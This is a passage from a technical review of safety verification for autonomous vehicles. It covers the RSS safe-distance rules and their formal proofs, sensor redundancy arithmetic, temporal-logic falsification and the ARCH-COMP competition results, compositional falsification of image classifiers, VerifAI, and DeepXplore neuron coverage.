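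Uncertain braking causes a different problem when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the vehicle in front. Suppose a car with a b_min of 7 m/s² is following a loaded truck that can brake at no more than 5 m/s², both at 30 m/s. The truck needs more room to stop than the car, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. The car actually needs a gap of 5 metres, because it gains on the truck while it responds and until its speed has dropped to the truck's. The smallest gap occurs partway through the braking, which the formula doesn't account for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this case by requiring b_min to be smaller than b_max, so a developer can't simply enter the true braking ability of each vehicle.

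### Proofs checked by machine

Hasuo describes an RSS rule as a pair of a condition that the car can check immediately (such as the safe distance) and a proper response. The rule must guarantee that there is no collision if the car starts the response while the condition holds and other road users behave responsibly. The response must also be responsible, so that other road users can rely on it in turn.

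For two cars in a single lane, Hasuo proves the first requirement mathematically but argues only informally for the second, because principles such as "don't cut in recklessly" have no exact definition. A proper response also typically ends with the car stopped, possibly in the middle of a highway. A later extension of RSS requires the rule to achieve a goal, such as reaching the hard shoulder, as well as prevent a collision.

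It is easy to make mistakes in long proofs by hand, so *Slow Down, Move Over* uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems in which a computer's decisions control continuous motion. The paper models two cars, each of which may choose any acceleration within its limits while the gap between them is safe. When the gap is unsafe, they must respond properly. The cars then move according to the laws of motion, and the cycle repeats any number of times. Because the model leaves the choice of acceleration open, a proof about it covers every controller that stays within the rules.

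The study proves that cars starting at a safe distance never collide, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. The proof for the same direction relies on a condition that every cycle preserves: if the rear car brakes at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car will stop at or behind the front car's stopping point.

The study also proves that the safe distance is optimal. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some behaviour that the rules allow ends in a collision. A shorter safe distance therefore requires different assumptions.

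To get from the model to a working program, someone has to fill in the choices that the model leaves open. The study does this in two steps:

1. It replaces each open choice with a definite one, such as "accelerate as hard as allowed", and proves that the resulting controller never does anything the general model rules out.
2. It translates the controller into Python, using translation rules that it proves correct.

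The safety proof therefore also applies to the Python code, although the study treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Developers can also run code translated from a model that nobody has proved safe yet. If the cars collide, the same collision is possible in the model, so the rules contain a mistake.

The study also uses the model to derive a monitor, a formula that checks at each time step whether the cars are still behaving as the model allows. In one simulation, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step after it should have started braking. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash. If the cars crash without an alarm, the model is wrong.

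These proofs cover only lengthwise motion. A car has to stop before it reverses, but it can change its sideways direction without stopping, so the same argument doesn't work for sideways motion. The model also leaves out tyre friction, which would make the equations of motion much harder to reason about. The criticism about slippery roads therefore applies to the machine-checked version too.

### Old data and the moment of blame

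The original rules allow time for a car to respond to a danger but assume that it notices the danger instantly. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the rules for a straight road precisely enough for a theorem prover, and added the delay with which a car observes itself and others. They argue informally that cars will crash if delayed measurements are used in the original formula. The later proof of optimality supports this argument, because a gap that is only just long enough leaves no margin for the delay.

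In the simplest case, all of the ego vehicle's information is 0.1 seconds old. This raises its effective response time to 0.6 seconds and the gap it needs from 58 metres to 63. A developer can solve this by including the delay in the response time.

Delayed data makes it harder to say who is to blame. RSS assigns duties according to whether the lengthwise or the sideways distance was the last to become unsafe, and Roohi and colleagues point out that two cars with delayed data can disagree about when the danger began. For example, the ego vehicle may be driving at 30 m/s when a car ahead in the next lane slows down and drifts towards its lane. If each car knows its own position exactly but sees the other where it was 0.1 seconds ago, about 3 metres farther back, the gap looks about 3 metres too short to the ego vehicle and 3 metres too long to the other car.

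The ego vehicle now detects that the lengthwise distance is unsafe before the other car does. If the sideways distance becomes unsafe between these two moments, the ego vehicle determines that the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the other car has to stop drifting. The other car determines that the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, so the ego vehicle has to brake. Neither car responds, and by the time RSS's fifth rule requires them to evade, it may be too late.

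Under RSS, every collision has at least one responsible party if there are no delays or hidden road users. Roohi and colleagues leave open whether this is still true with delays. None of the nine automatic verification tools they examined could express the question. The KeYmaera X proofs don't settle it either, because they don't model delayed observations or sideways motion.

### Crashes between other people

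An RSS car checks each neighbour separately, so a crash between two other cars doesn't count against it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that a driver can help cause such a crash. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car hits the second.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas make the objection precise with a logic of obligations. In this logic, an agent deliberately brings something about if its action guarantees the result and it could have acted otherwise. Refraining counts as something an agent does, and refraining from refraining is the same as acting. They read RSS as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating a crash between others, so in this logic RSS allows the car to facilitate the crash.

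The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on how much the first driver controls. In the braking example, the third car would have stopped in time if it had kept a safe distance, so it would be at fault under RSS for following too closely. Assigning blame this way is reasonable for settling a claim for damages, but it is a weak standard for careful driving because a car could repeatedly set off pile-ups without ever being at fault under RSS.

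Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also find a gap in the wording of "right of way is given, not taken". The rule forbids drivers to take priority but doesn't require anyone to give it, so everyone might wait forever. They suggest requiring the drivers, as a group, to let someone go. The formulas in the original paper mostly avoid this by giving one of the two routes priority.

### Judging sensors by the decisions they lead to

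RSS needs true positions and speeds, but sensors supply only estimates. A sensing system may miss an object, report one that isn't there, measure its position or speed wrongly, or misinterpret it, for example by mistaking the colour of a traffic light. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that an error's size is a poor guide to its importance. For example, misreading the light for the left-turn lane makes no difference if the car is driving straight on.

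"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes judging sensing by its effect on the planner's decisions. Let Q(s, a) be a score for how good action a is in the true situation s. The planner doesn't know s, so it picks the action that scores highest in the situation its sensors report. The sensing is good enough if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true score of this action is within ε of the best possible score. The developer chooses the tolerances δ and ε, and can set several pairs so that serious mistakes must be rarer than mild ones.

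The paper gives an example of a small sensing error that matters a great deal. The ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s, and another vehicle is standing 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the ego vehicle's lane and there is no time to change lanes, the ego vehicle must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If it is at the side of the road, the ego vehicle does not need to brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 metres apart, so an error of less than 3.5% of the distance is enough to confuse them.

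An error of 5 metres along the road would hardly matter, since it would change the necessary braking only from 3 to 3.1 m/s², but 5 metres sideways is more than one lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore express lengthwise errors as a share of the distance and sideways errors in lane widths.

This test is for ride comfort. For safety, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety paper distinguishes two kinds of critical mistake. In a *miss*, the sensing system takes a dangerous situation for a safe one. In a *ghost*, it takes a safe situation for a dangerous one, so the car may brake hard for no reason with another car close behind.

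They expect inaccurate measurements to cause few critical mistakes, because a comfortable ride keeps the car far from the edge of the safe distance. Whether it does depends on the parameters. One planning goal they mention is to follow another car at a distance of two seconds, which is 60 metres at 30 m/s. This is less than 2 metres more than the safe gap in the example above, so a 3% measurement error is enough to use up the difference. If measured distances may be up to 10% too long, the ego vehicle should keep a measured gap of at least 64 metres. A larger margin does not help if the sensors miss a car completely.

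### Can three subsystems reach one error in a billion hours?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one safety-critical sensing error in 10⁹ hours. Testing this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose to build three separate subsystems instead, each based on a different technology, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with a laser). Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The calculation then goes as follows:

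1. Each subsystem has a miss in any given hour with a probability of at most p.
2. The car misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability for any one pair is at most p². If not, it is at most c·p², where c says how many times more often they fail together than they would by chance.
3. There are three pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3·c·p².
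4. The same holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6·c·p².

If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Testing a subsystem to 10⁻⁵ takes on the order of 10⁵ hours, which about 330 cars could record in a year. (By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without an error, which is still feasible.)

Everything depends on c, which can't be larger than about 1.7 if the car is to meet the target. Another way to see this is to ask how often a second subsystem fails when the first one does:

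| Share of one subsystem's errors that a second one also makes | c | Errors per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (independent) | 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the subsystems share one error in a thousand, the bound is 60 times the target. Weather alone could cause this much overlap. Suppose it is foggy in 1% of all hours and every error happens in fog. Each subsystem then has an error rate of 10⁻³ in foggy hours. Even if their errors are otherwise independent, the probability that two of them fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁶ when it is foggy and 10⁻⁸ overall, which is 100 times p².

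Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Radar works well in bad weather. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, and the calculation counts these two kinds of error separately. They add that a subsystem impaired by fog will make the car drive slowly, so braking for a nonexistent object does little harm.

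These are good reasons to expect a smaller c than in the fog example, but they don't show that c is below 1.7. Subsystems with different sensors can still share a weakness, for instance if developers trained the software for all of them on recordings without overturned trucks.

The test drives also can't show whether subsystems tend to fail together. To confirm directly that two subsystems fail together less than 1.7 times in 10¹⁰ hours, a developer would need at least 6 × 10⁹ hours of driving, six times as many as the scheme was supposed to avoid. In 10⁵ hours, a subsystem that just meets its own target misses about once, which is far too few misses to tell whether the others tend to fail at the same time.

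## Searching for violations: temporal logic and compositional falsification

Rare failures may take billions of hours of recorded driving to appear. In a simulator, a program can search for them instead. It needs a requirement precise enough to compute, a measure of how close each run came to breaking it, and a way to choose the next run. Engineers call this kind of search falsification.

### A requirement with a number attached

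Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote the RSS rules in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which is used both to state the requirement and to compute the number. For example, the requirement "the gap always stays at least 5 metres" becomes G[0,T] (gap ≥ 5), where G means "always" and T is the length of the run.

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s and starts to brake at 5 m/s² when the car is 25.7 metres away:

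| Time | Gap | Gap minus 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25.7 m | 20.7 |
| 1 s | 13.2 m | 8.2 |
| 2 s | 5.7 m | 0.7 |
| 3 s (stopped) | 3.2 m | −1.8 |

The robustness value of this run is −1.8, the smallest number in the last column. It is negative, so the run violates the requirement by 1.8 metres. A run whose smallest gap was 6 metres would have a robustness value of +1.

Longer requirements get their value from the values of their parts:

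- "x is at least c" has the value x − c.
- "Not A" has the value of A with the sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always A" has the lowest value that A takes during the stated time, and "eventually A" the highest.
- "A until B" needs a moment when B is true, with A true up to then. For each candidate moment, take the smaller of B's value at that moment and A's lowest value so far. The result is the largest of these.

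### How a falsifier searches

The robustness value is useful because it distinguishes between runs that pass. If the ego vehicle in the example starts at 13 m/s, it stops 8.8 metres from the other car and the robustness value is 3.8. At 14 m/s, the value is 1.1. A pass/fail check returns the same result for both runs, but the drop in robustness is a reason to try a higher speed, and at 15 m/s the vehicle violates the requirement.

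Breach and S-TaLiRo, two long-established falsifiers, automate this search. The tester describes the inputs with a short list of numbers, such as the starting speed and the position of the brake pedal at a few moments. The falsifier picks values, runs the simulator and computes the robustness value. An optimizer then chooses new inputs that are likely to lower the robustness value. The loop ends when that value is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

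*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a standard benchmark, a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The falsifier sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments of a 50-second run and the brake at three, and fills in the values between them, so it searches over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards takes the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, for a robustness value of 0.4. Full throttle throughout takes it to 120.2, which breaks the limit by 0.2.

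A search that accepts only inputs that lower the number can get stuck in a local minimum. For example, a planner might brake behind a slow car at moderate speeds but change lanes at high ones. Raising the speed then shrinks the gap until the planner changes lanes, which makes the gap grow again. The search stops just below that speed, even if a much higher speed would cause a crash. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, sometimes accepts a worse input to escape, but it can still get stuck. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats 300 iterations without a new lowest value as a sign that the search has settled in a local minimum.

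Mixed units can also mislead the search. Another benchmark requires that, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car stays below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. To violate this rule, the car must reach 35 in those four seconds while the engine stays below 3,000 for all 30. Suppose that in one run the engine peaks at 3,500 and the car at 30. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the robustness value is the larger of 500 (the engine's excess) and 5 (the car's margin). Raising the car's speed to 34 cuts its margin to 1, but the robustness value is still 500. The optimizer therefore responds only to the engine speed. It reduces the throttle, which also slows the car and makes a violation less likely.

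Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. Recording the engine speed per hour instead of per minute makes it worse, because the 500 becomes 30,000 although the requirement is the same. Zhang and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, which divides its attempts among several options according to how well each has worked so far, and they measure success by the progress of the downhill search. A developer can also divide each quantity by its usual range, but then the choice of range influences the direction of the search.

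### Results from the falsification competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition, compares falsifiers on shared simulation models, among them a car's gearbox, a line of five cars, a pacemaker and a steam condenser. Each tool makes ten attempts per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the organizers rerun the reported violations where their checking program supports the model. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compare eight tools and decline to name a winner. Two requirements for the gearbox model show why:

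| Search method | Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting up |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 48 simulations |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimization) | 5 of 10, after 1,132 | 10 of 10, after 37 |
| ForeSee (built for the scale problem) | 8 of 10, after 473 | 10 of 10, after 40 |
| CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | 10 of 10, after 31 | 10 of 10, after 23 |
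| GLLMPro (a large language model) | 10 of 10, after 1 | 10 of 10, after 161 |

The simulation counts are averages over the successful attempts. Random sampling fails on the speed limit because it seldom draws a high throttle and a brake near zero at all the right moments. The language model succeeds at once because its prompt contains the names "throttle" and "brake", which make full throttle and no braking the obvious first try. The gear change has no such obvious answer, and there the language model needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling.

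Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool and had the same experience. It beat the best entry of the 2025 competition on 12 of 21 requirements and tied on two more. For six requirements, the first simulation of every attempt found a violation. The tool found no violations of two gear-change requirements, though it had only 100 simulations per attempt. These benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the language model's training data.

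Many of the requirements are easy to violate. In the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, random sampling found violations of 12 of the 21 in all ten attempts. So it isn't surprising that the optimizer in the highway experiment with RSS found violations slightly less often than random runs did. A more sophisticated search helps when violations are rare, but a tester doesn't know beforehand whether they are.

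Failing to find a violation does not prove that a system meets its requirement, as the steam condenser shows. Its pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of the run, and no entry in 2026 broke this requirement. A year earlier, a tool called FReaK had broken it in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average, but FReaK did not take part in 2026. FReaK builds a simplified model of the system and searches that first. It also misses some violations. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that in the 2024 competition FReaK could not break two requirements, one for a fighter aircraft and one for a car's fuel control, that a search based on decision trees did break.

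Some tools also estimate how common violations are. Part-X, which belongs to Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates the share of all possible inputs that violate a requirement. For the steam condenser, the upper limit of its 95% interval was zero, although violating inputs exist. They may be a tiny share of the total. The upper limit was also zero for a requirement for second gear, which is harder to explain because Part-X had found violations in all ten of its attempts. Random sampling needed about 74 simulations to find a violation of that requirement, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it. Khandait and colleagues do not interpret these bounds.

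### Separating the camera from the car

None of the competition's models has a camera. Their inputs are a handful of signals, whereas a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. An optimizer can't usefully vary these numbers one at a time, and almost every combination of them produces noise rather than a picture of a road.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, get around this by searching the car's motion and the pictures separately. Their car has an emergency brake and a classifier, a neural network that decides whether a picture contains an obstacle. One round of the method goes as follows:

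1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, which needs no pictures. Simulate many starting conditions, such as speed and distance, and note which are safe. If the car crashes here, the fault lies outside the classifier, and the method reports it straight away.
2. Replace the classifier with one that is always wrong and simulate again.
3. Keep the starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the always-wrong one. This is the region of uncertainty, where the classifier's answers decide the outcome.
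4. Generate pictures that match these conditions, show them to the real classifier and collect its mistakes.
5. Run the complete model, with the real classifier, on the conditions and pictures from step 4. Report the runs that violate the requirement.

If there are none, the method updates the region and tries again until time runs out. A tester may skip steps 2 and 3 and examine every condition that is safe with a perfect classifier, but this means looking at more pictures.

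For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues describe a picture of a car on a desert road by three numbers between 0 and 1, which give the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. A program uses these numbers to paste the car into the picture, so the right answer is known without anyone labeling the picture.

They then pick points that cover this three-dimensional space evenly. Random points form clumps and leave holes. A Halton sequence avoids both by counting in some base, reversing the digits and putting them behind the decimal point. In base 2 the sequence starts with 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and each new point falls into a large remaining gap. Each dimension uses a different prime as its base.

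The method interpolates between the sampled points to make a rough map of where the classifier fails. Dreossi and colleagues drew such maps for AlexNet and Inception-v3, two well-known image networks, from 1,000 pictures each. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the lanes. Inception-v3 was more accurate, but the sampling found one mistake surrounded by correct answers. On 300 further pictures, the maps failed to match the networks' results in 9% of cases for AlexNet and 17% for Inception-v3, so they are only a guide to where to look for failures.

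### The emergency-braking study

The full method was tried on a simulated car approaching a stationary one, at up to 40 mph and from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures the distance exactly, but only within 30 metres. Beyond that, only the classifier can warn the car. The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero.

Dreossi and colleagues paired starting conditions in the region of uncertainty with pictures that AlexNet got wrong:

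| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No collision |

Some of AlexNet's mistakes cause a collision and others are harmless. In the collisions, the image was dim and the stationary car stood in the middle of the road. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the car to one side, where AlexNet recognizes it, the run starting at 27 mph and 45 metres ended safely with a value of 9.09, and the run starting at 31 mph and 56 metres ended safely with 12.41. This is good evidence that AlexNet's failure to recognize the car caused those two crashes.

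The isolated mistake by Inception-v3 had no effect because it concerned a car 4.88 metres away, where the system relies on the radar. From that distance, the ego vehicle crashes at any speed between 4 and 40 mph, whatever the network outputs. A test of the network alone would have counted this mistake the same as any other.

The collisions are also a little surprising. A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 12.5 metres, so a radar that detects the obstacle at 30 metres should leave plenty of room even if the camera misses it. Dreossi and colleagues don't explain why the simulated car fails to stop in time. The braking logic may contribute to the collisions as much as AlexNet does, and changing it may be easier than training a better network.

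### A cow on the road

In another study, Dreossi and colleagues modified a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The car steers along a fixed path and brakes when a network reports a cow. They trained the network on 800 road images and tested it on another 200, of which it classified 95% correctly.

Then they varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres, its rotation, and the amount of red in the picture. The pictures the network got wrong included a cluster of similar ones and an isolated case. In most of the simulations they ran with misclassified pictures, the car hit the cow. They give no count and skipped the comparison between a perfect classifier and one that is always wrong.

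The cluster helps to explain how a 95% accurate network can be dangerous. Suppose the car takes five pictures of a cow while it still has time to react. If the network had an independent 5% chance of missing the cow in each picture, it would miss the cow in all five only about 3 times in 10 million. But a cow that stands at an awkward angle in reddish light looks much the same in the next picture. If the network misses 5% of cows in every picture and never misses the others, its validation accuracy is still 95%, but the car fails to react to one cow in 20.

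### What the region of uncertainty can miss

The link between the pictures and the simulated car is weak in the emergency-braking study because someone had to decide by hand which picture belongs to which distance. The published examples fit the rule that the picture's distance value is the real distance divided by 200, so 40 metres becomes 0.2. If the pasted car is too large or too small for its supposed distance, the tester collects mistakes that the network would not make at that distance and misses mistakes that it would make. Dreossi and colleagues point out that a simulator or image renderer can supply this link automatically.

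Both studies also use a stationary obstacle. A moving car can brake, drift or respond to the ego vehicle, and each possibility adds inputs to the search. Neither study measures how many fewer simulations a search needs when it uses the region of uncertainty than when it ignores it.

A deeper problem is in step 3. It discards every starting condition that is safe with an always-wrong classifier, which assumes that a classifier can do no more harm than by always being wrong. That need not be true. Suppose that a camera detection starts a one-second warning to the driver, during which the car does not brake by itself, and that the radar brakes at once if no warning is in progress. The ego vehicle approaches a stopped car at 15 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 metres to stop:

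| Classifier | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Warning from 60 m to 45 m, then braking | Stops 22.5 m away |
| Always wrong | No warning, radar brakes at 30 m | Stops 7.5 m away |
| Right only from 31 m | Warning from 31 m to 16 m, then braking | Crashes at 8 m/s (18 mph) |

Both extremes are safe, so the method never examines this starting condition and misses the crash. A flickering classifier that restarts the warning could do even more damage.

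The shortcut is sound only if an additional correct answer never makes the outcome worse. Testers can check this condition for a simple brake, but it is doubtful for a planner that starts a manoeuvre, abandons it and starts again. Dreossi and colleagues also propose proving a car safe by proving both extreme versions safe and then covering the region between them. The same condition matters for this extension. In the example, both proofs would succeed and the region would be empty.

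### VerifAI: searching over scenes

The same research group at Berkeley later built a general toolkit, *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), which runs the complete system, including the classifier, in every simulation. Because it doesn't rely on the two extreme classifiers, it can find crashes that happen when the classifier errs only intermittently.

The tester lists the features of a scene that may vary, such as the positions and colours of the cars, either directly or in Scenic, a language for describing scenes. VerifAI chooses values for these features, sends them to a simulator, and computes a robustness value from the resulting run. It can ignore earlier results when choosing values, for example by sampling at random or from a Halton sequence. It can also use those results, as in cross-entropy sampling, which shifts its choices towards the kinds of scene that have produced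 low robustness values. VerifAI records each violation as a row in an error table, with a column for each feature.

In one experiment, the ego vehicle had to steer around a broken-down car behind a row of traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the ego vehicle changed lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. VerifAI varied the positions and directions of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the ego vehicle's speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange. The ego vehicle then changed lanes too late and hit the broken-down car.

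Varying features of the scene instead of pixels produces failures that a tester can understand at once and could meet on a real road, such as the one with the orange car. But VerifAI can only find problems that involve the listed features, so it would have missed this failure if the tester had not thought to vary the car's colour.

### Retraining on the failures

Developers can train the network on the failures they find. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) generated road pictures from 35 backgrounds and 36 car models. Each picture contained one to three cars, with varying positions, brightness, contrast and colour. They added a picture to the training set only if the network found fewer than three quarters of the cars in it, or if fewer than three quarters of the network's detections were real cars. Because no picture contained more than three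 cars, missing one was enough to meet the first condition.

They also used the error table to look for patterns, such as missed white cars on forest roads, and to generate more pictures of that kind. They report that their method improved the network more than conventional augmentation, which crops, flips or recolours existing pictures regardless of what the network has already learned. But all their pictures came from the same generator, so the comparison does not cover real photographs.

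In a larger test of the idea, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). TaxiNet's neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. In each 30-second run, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay that close until the end. This requirement combines the temporal operators "eventually" and "always".

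In more than 4,000 random simulations, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55% of the time. Plotting the results against each feature showed that it did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed its own. It also behaved erratically on sunny afternoons. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which appears in the camera image after noon. They switched off shadows in the simulator, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also used the perfect-classifier step to diagnose the failures, rerunning them with the true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run now met the requirement, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

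They then trained new versions of the network, each on as many images as the original:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes (Halton) | 83% | 0.6% |
| Scenes concentrated on the weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from a broad mix of scenes, not from the failures. The version that concentrated on the weak spots did better at the runway crossing but worse than the other new versions on the rest of the runway.

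Adding images to an existing set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network trained on random scenes, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. More random scenes raised the figure to 85%. Images that VerifAI had concentrated on failures left it at 82%, and images of the runway crossing alone lowered it to 73%. This doesn't refute the earlier result with road pictures, which came from a different network and task. But a developer can't assume that a network trained on its failures will drive better, and has to run the whole system again to find out, including the scenes that it used to handle well.

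### Measured error rates instead of extremes

Newer work replaces the perfect and always-wrong classifiers with statistical models of the network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model for each environmental condition. It assumes the developer has recorded sensor readings for every combination of condition and vehicle state. The developer uses these to measure how often the network reports each possible estimate, then combines the rates with models of the controller and the vehicle. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. The developer can then calculate how likely the system is to reach an error state, such as a collision.

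Unlike the region of uncertainty, this covers classifiers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But such a chain samples a new error at every step. For the cow at an awkward angle, it would give five misses in a row a very low probability unless the developer had included the angle in the condition or the state. Each variable added this way also multiplies the number of combinations that need recordings.

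Checking a rule about the gap requires measuring the gap, and a driving network that works directly on images may never compute it. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore builds its temporal rules from conditions on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents what its sensors record. This matters most for checking a system while it operates, because a falsifier can read the exact gap from the simulator even if the network under test never computes it.

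## DeepXplore: comparing networks and counting active neurons

Generated pictures of a road come with correct labels, but people must label real photographs by hand, which few developers can afford for millions of images. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) looked for ways to find a network's mistakes without labels and to measure how thoroughly a set of images tests the network.

Engineers often measure how thoroughly they have tested ordinary software by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Tests can't reveal a mistake in a line that never runs. But a neural network's code is short, and nearly all of it runs for every image. The code multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results, and the weights contain what the network has learned. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input ran 100%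 of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one small unit of a network. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number that depends on this sum. In many networks, that number is the sum itself if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as active if its output is above a threshold t. The neuron coverage of a set of tests T is then

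NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

where N is the set of all neurons, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and the bars count the members of a set. (The formula printed in the paper requires a neuron to be active for *all* x in T, so adding a test could never raise the coverage. The experiments use "at least one".)

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to calculate by hand. Their network takes two numbers as input and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. With a threshold of 0, two inputs produce these outputs:

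| Input | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 8 | 4 of 6 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 12, 8 | 3 of 6 |

Each of the six neurons is active for at least one of the inputs, so these two tests already reach 100% coverage. With a threshold of 1, coverage falls to 67%, because two neurons in the first layer never exceed 1.

### Other networks as the oracle

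Programmers have long tested compilers by giving several of them the same program. If the results differ, at least one compiler has a fault, and programmers can detect this without knowing the right result beforehand. This is called differential testing. For driving, it means showing the same image to several steering networks. If one turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong.

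Networks trained for the same task agree on most ordinary images. DeepXplore therefore starts with an image on which they agree and changes it until they don't. It tries to make the following number as large as possible:

obj(x) = Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x)

Here x is the image and c is the class that all the networks initially give it, such as "car". F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to this class. DeepXplore picks one network, j, at random, and the sum runs over all the others. The last term, f_n(x), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three terms.

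Suppose three networks give "car" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and DeepXplore has picked the third. With λ₁ at 1, the first two terms come to 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 = 0.8. If a change to the image lowers only the third network's probability, to 0.4, their sum rises to 1.3. The neuron term is meant to add variety, since a search for disagreement alone might find the same failure repeatedly.

The search then works as follows:

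1. Take an unlabelled image that all the networks classify alike, and pick one network at random.
2. Pick an inactive neuron and compute the gradient of the objective, which shows for each pixel how the objective changes if that pixel gets slightly brighter. Training a network uses a similar calculation, but there the weights change and the image stays fixed.
3. Adjust the gradient so that the change to the image stays plausible.
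4. Multiply the gradient by a step size and add it to the image.
5. If the chosen network now disagrees with the others, save the image, record which neurons it activated and go on to the next starting image. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The program stops when the neuron coverage reaches a target set by the tester.

For step 3, Pei and colleagues use three constraints on images. The first imitates lighting by making all pixels brighter or darker by the same amount, depending on the average of the gradient. The second imitates something covering part of the lens by allowing changes only inside one small rectangle. The third imitates dirt by darkening several tiny patches.

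Under the lighting constraint, only the overall brightness can change, so the search is much simpler than it looks from the formula. With the paper's step size of 10 and pixel values from 0 to 255, about 25 steps are enough to turn any image completely black or white. A program could try all of these brightness levels without computing a gradient. Pei and colleagues don't compare DeepXplore with such a search.

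### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. The networks have 132,057 neurons in total, only 3% of them in the three driving networks. These three are versions of DAVE-2, an Nvidia design that turns a camera image into a steering angle. All three were trained on the same 101,396 Udacity images, each labelled with a human driver's steering angle.

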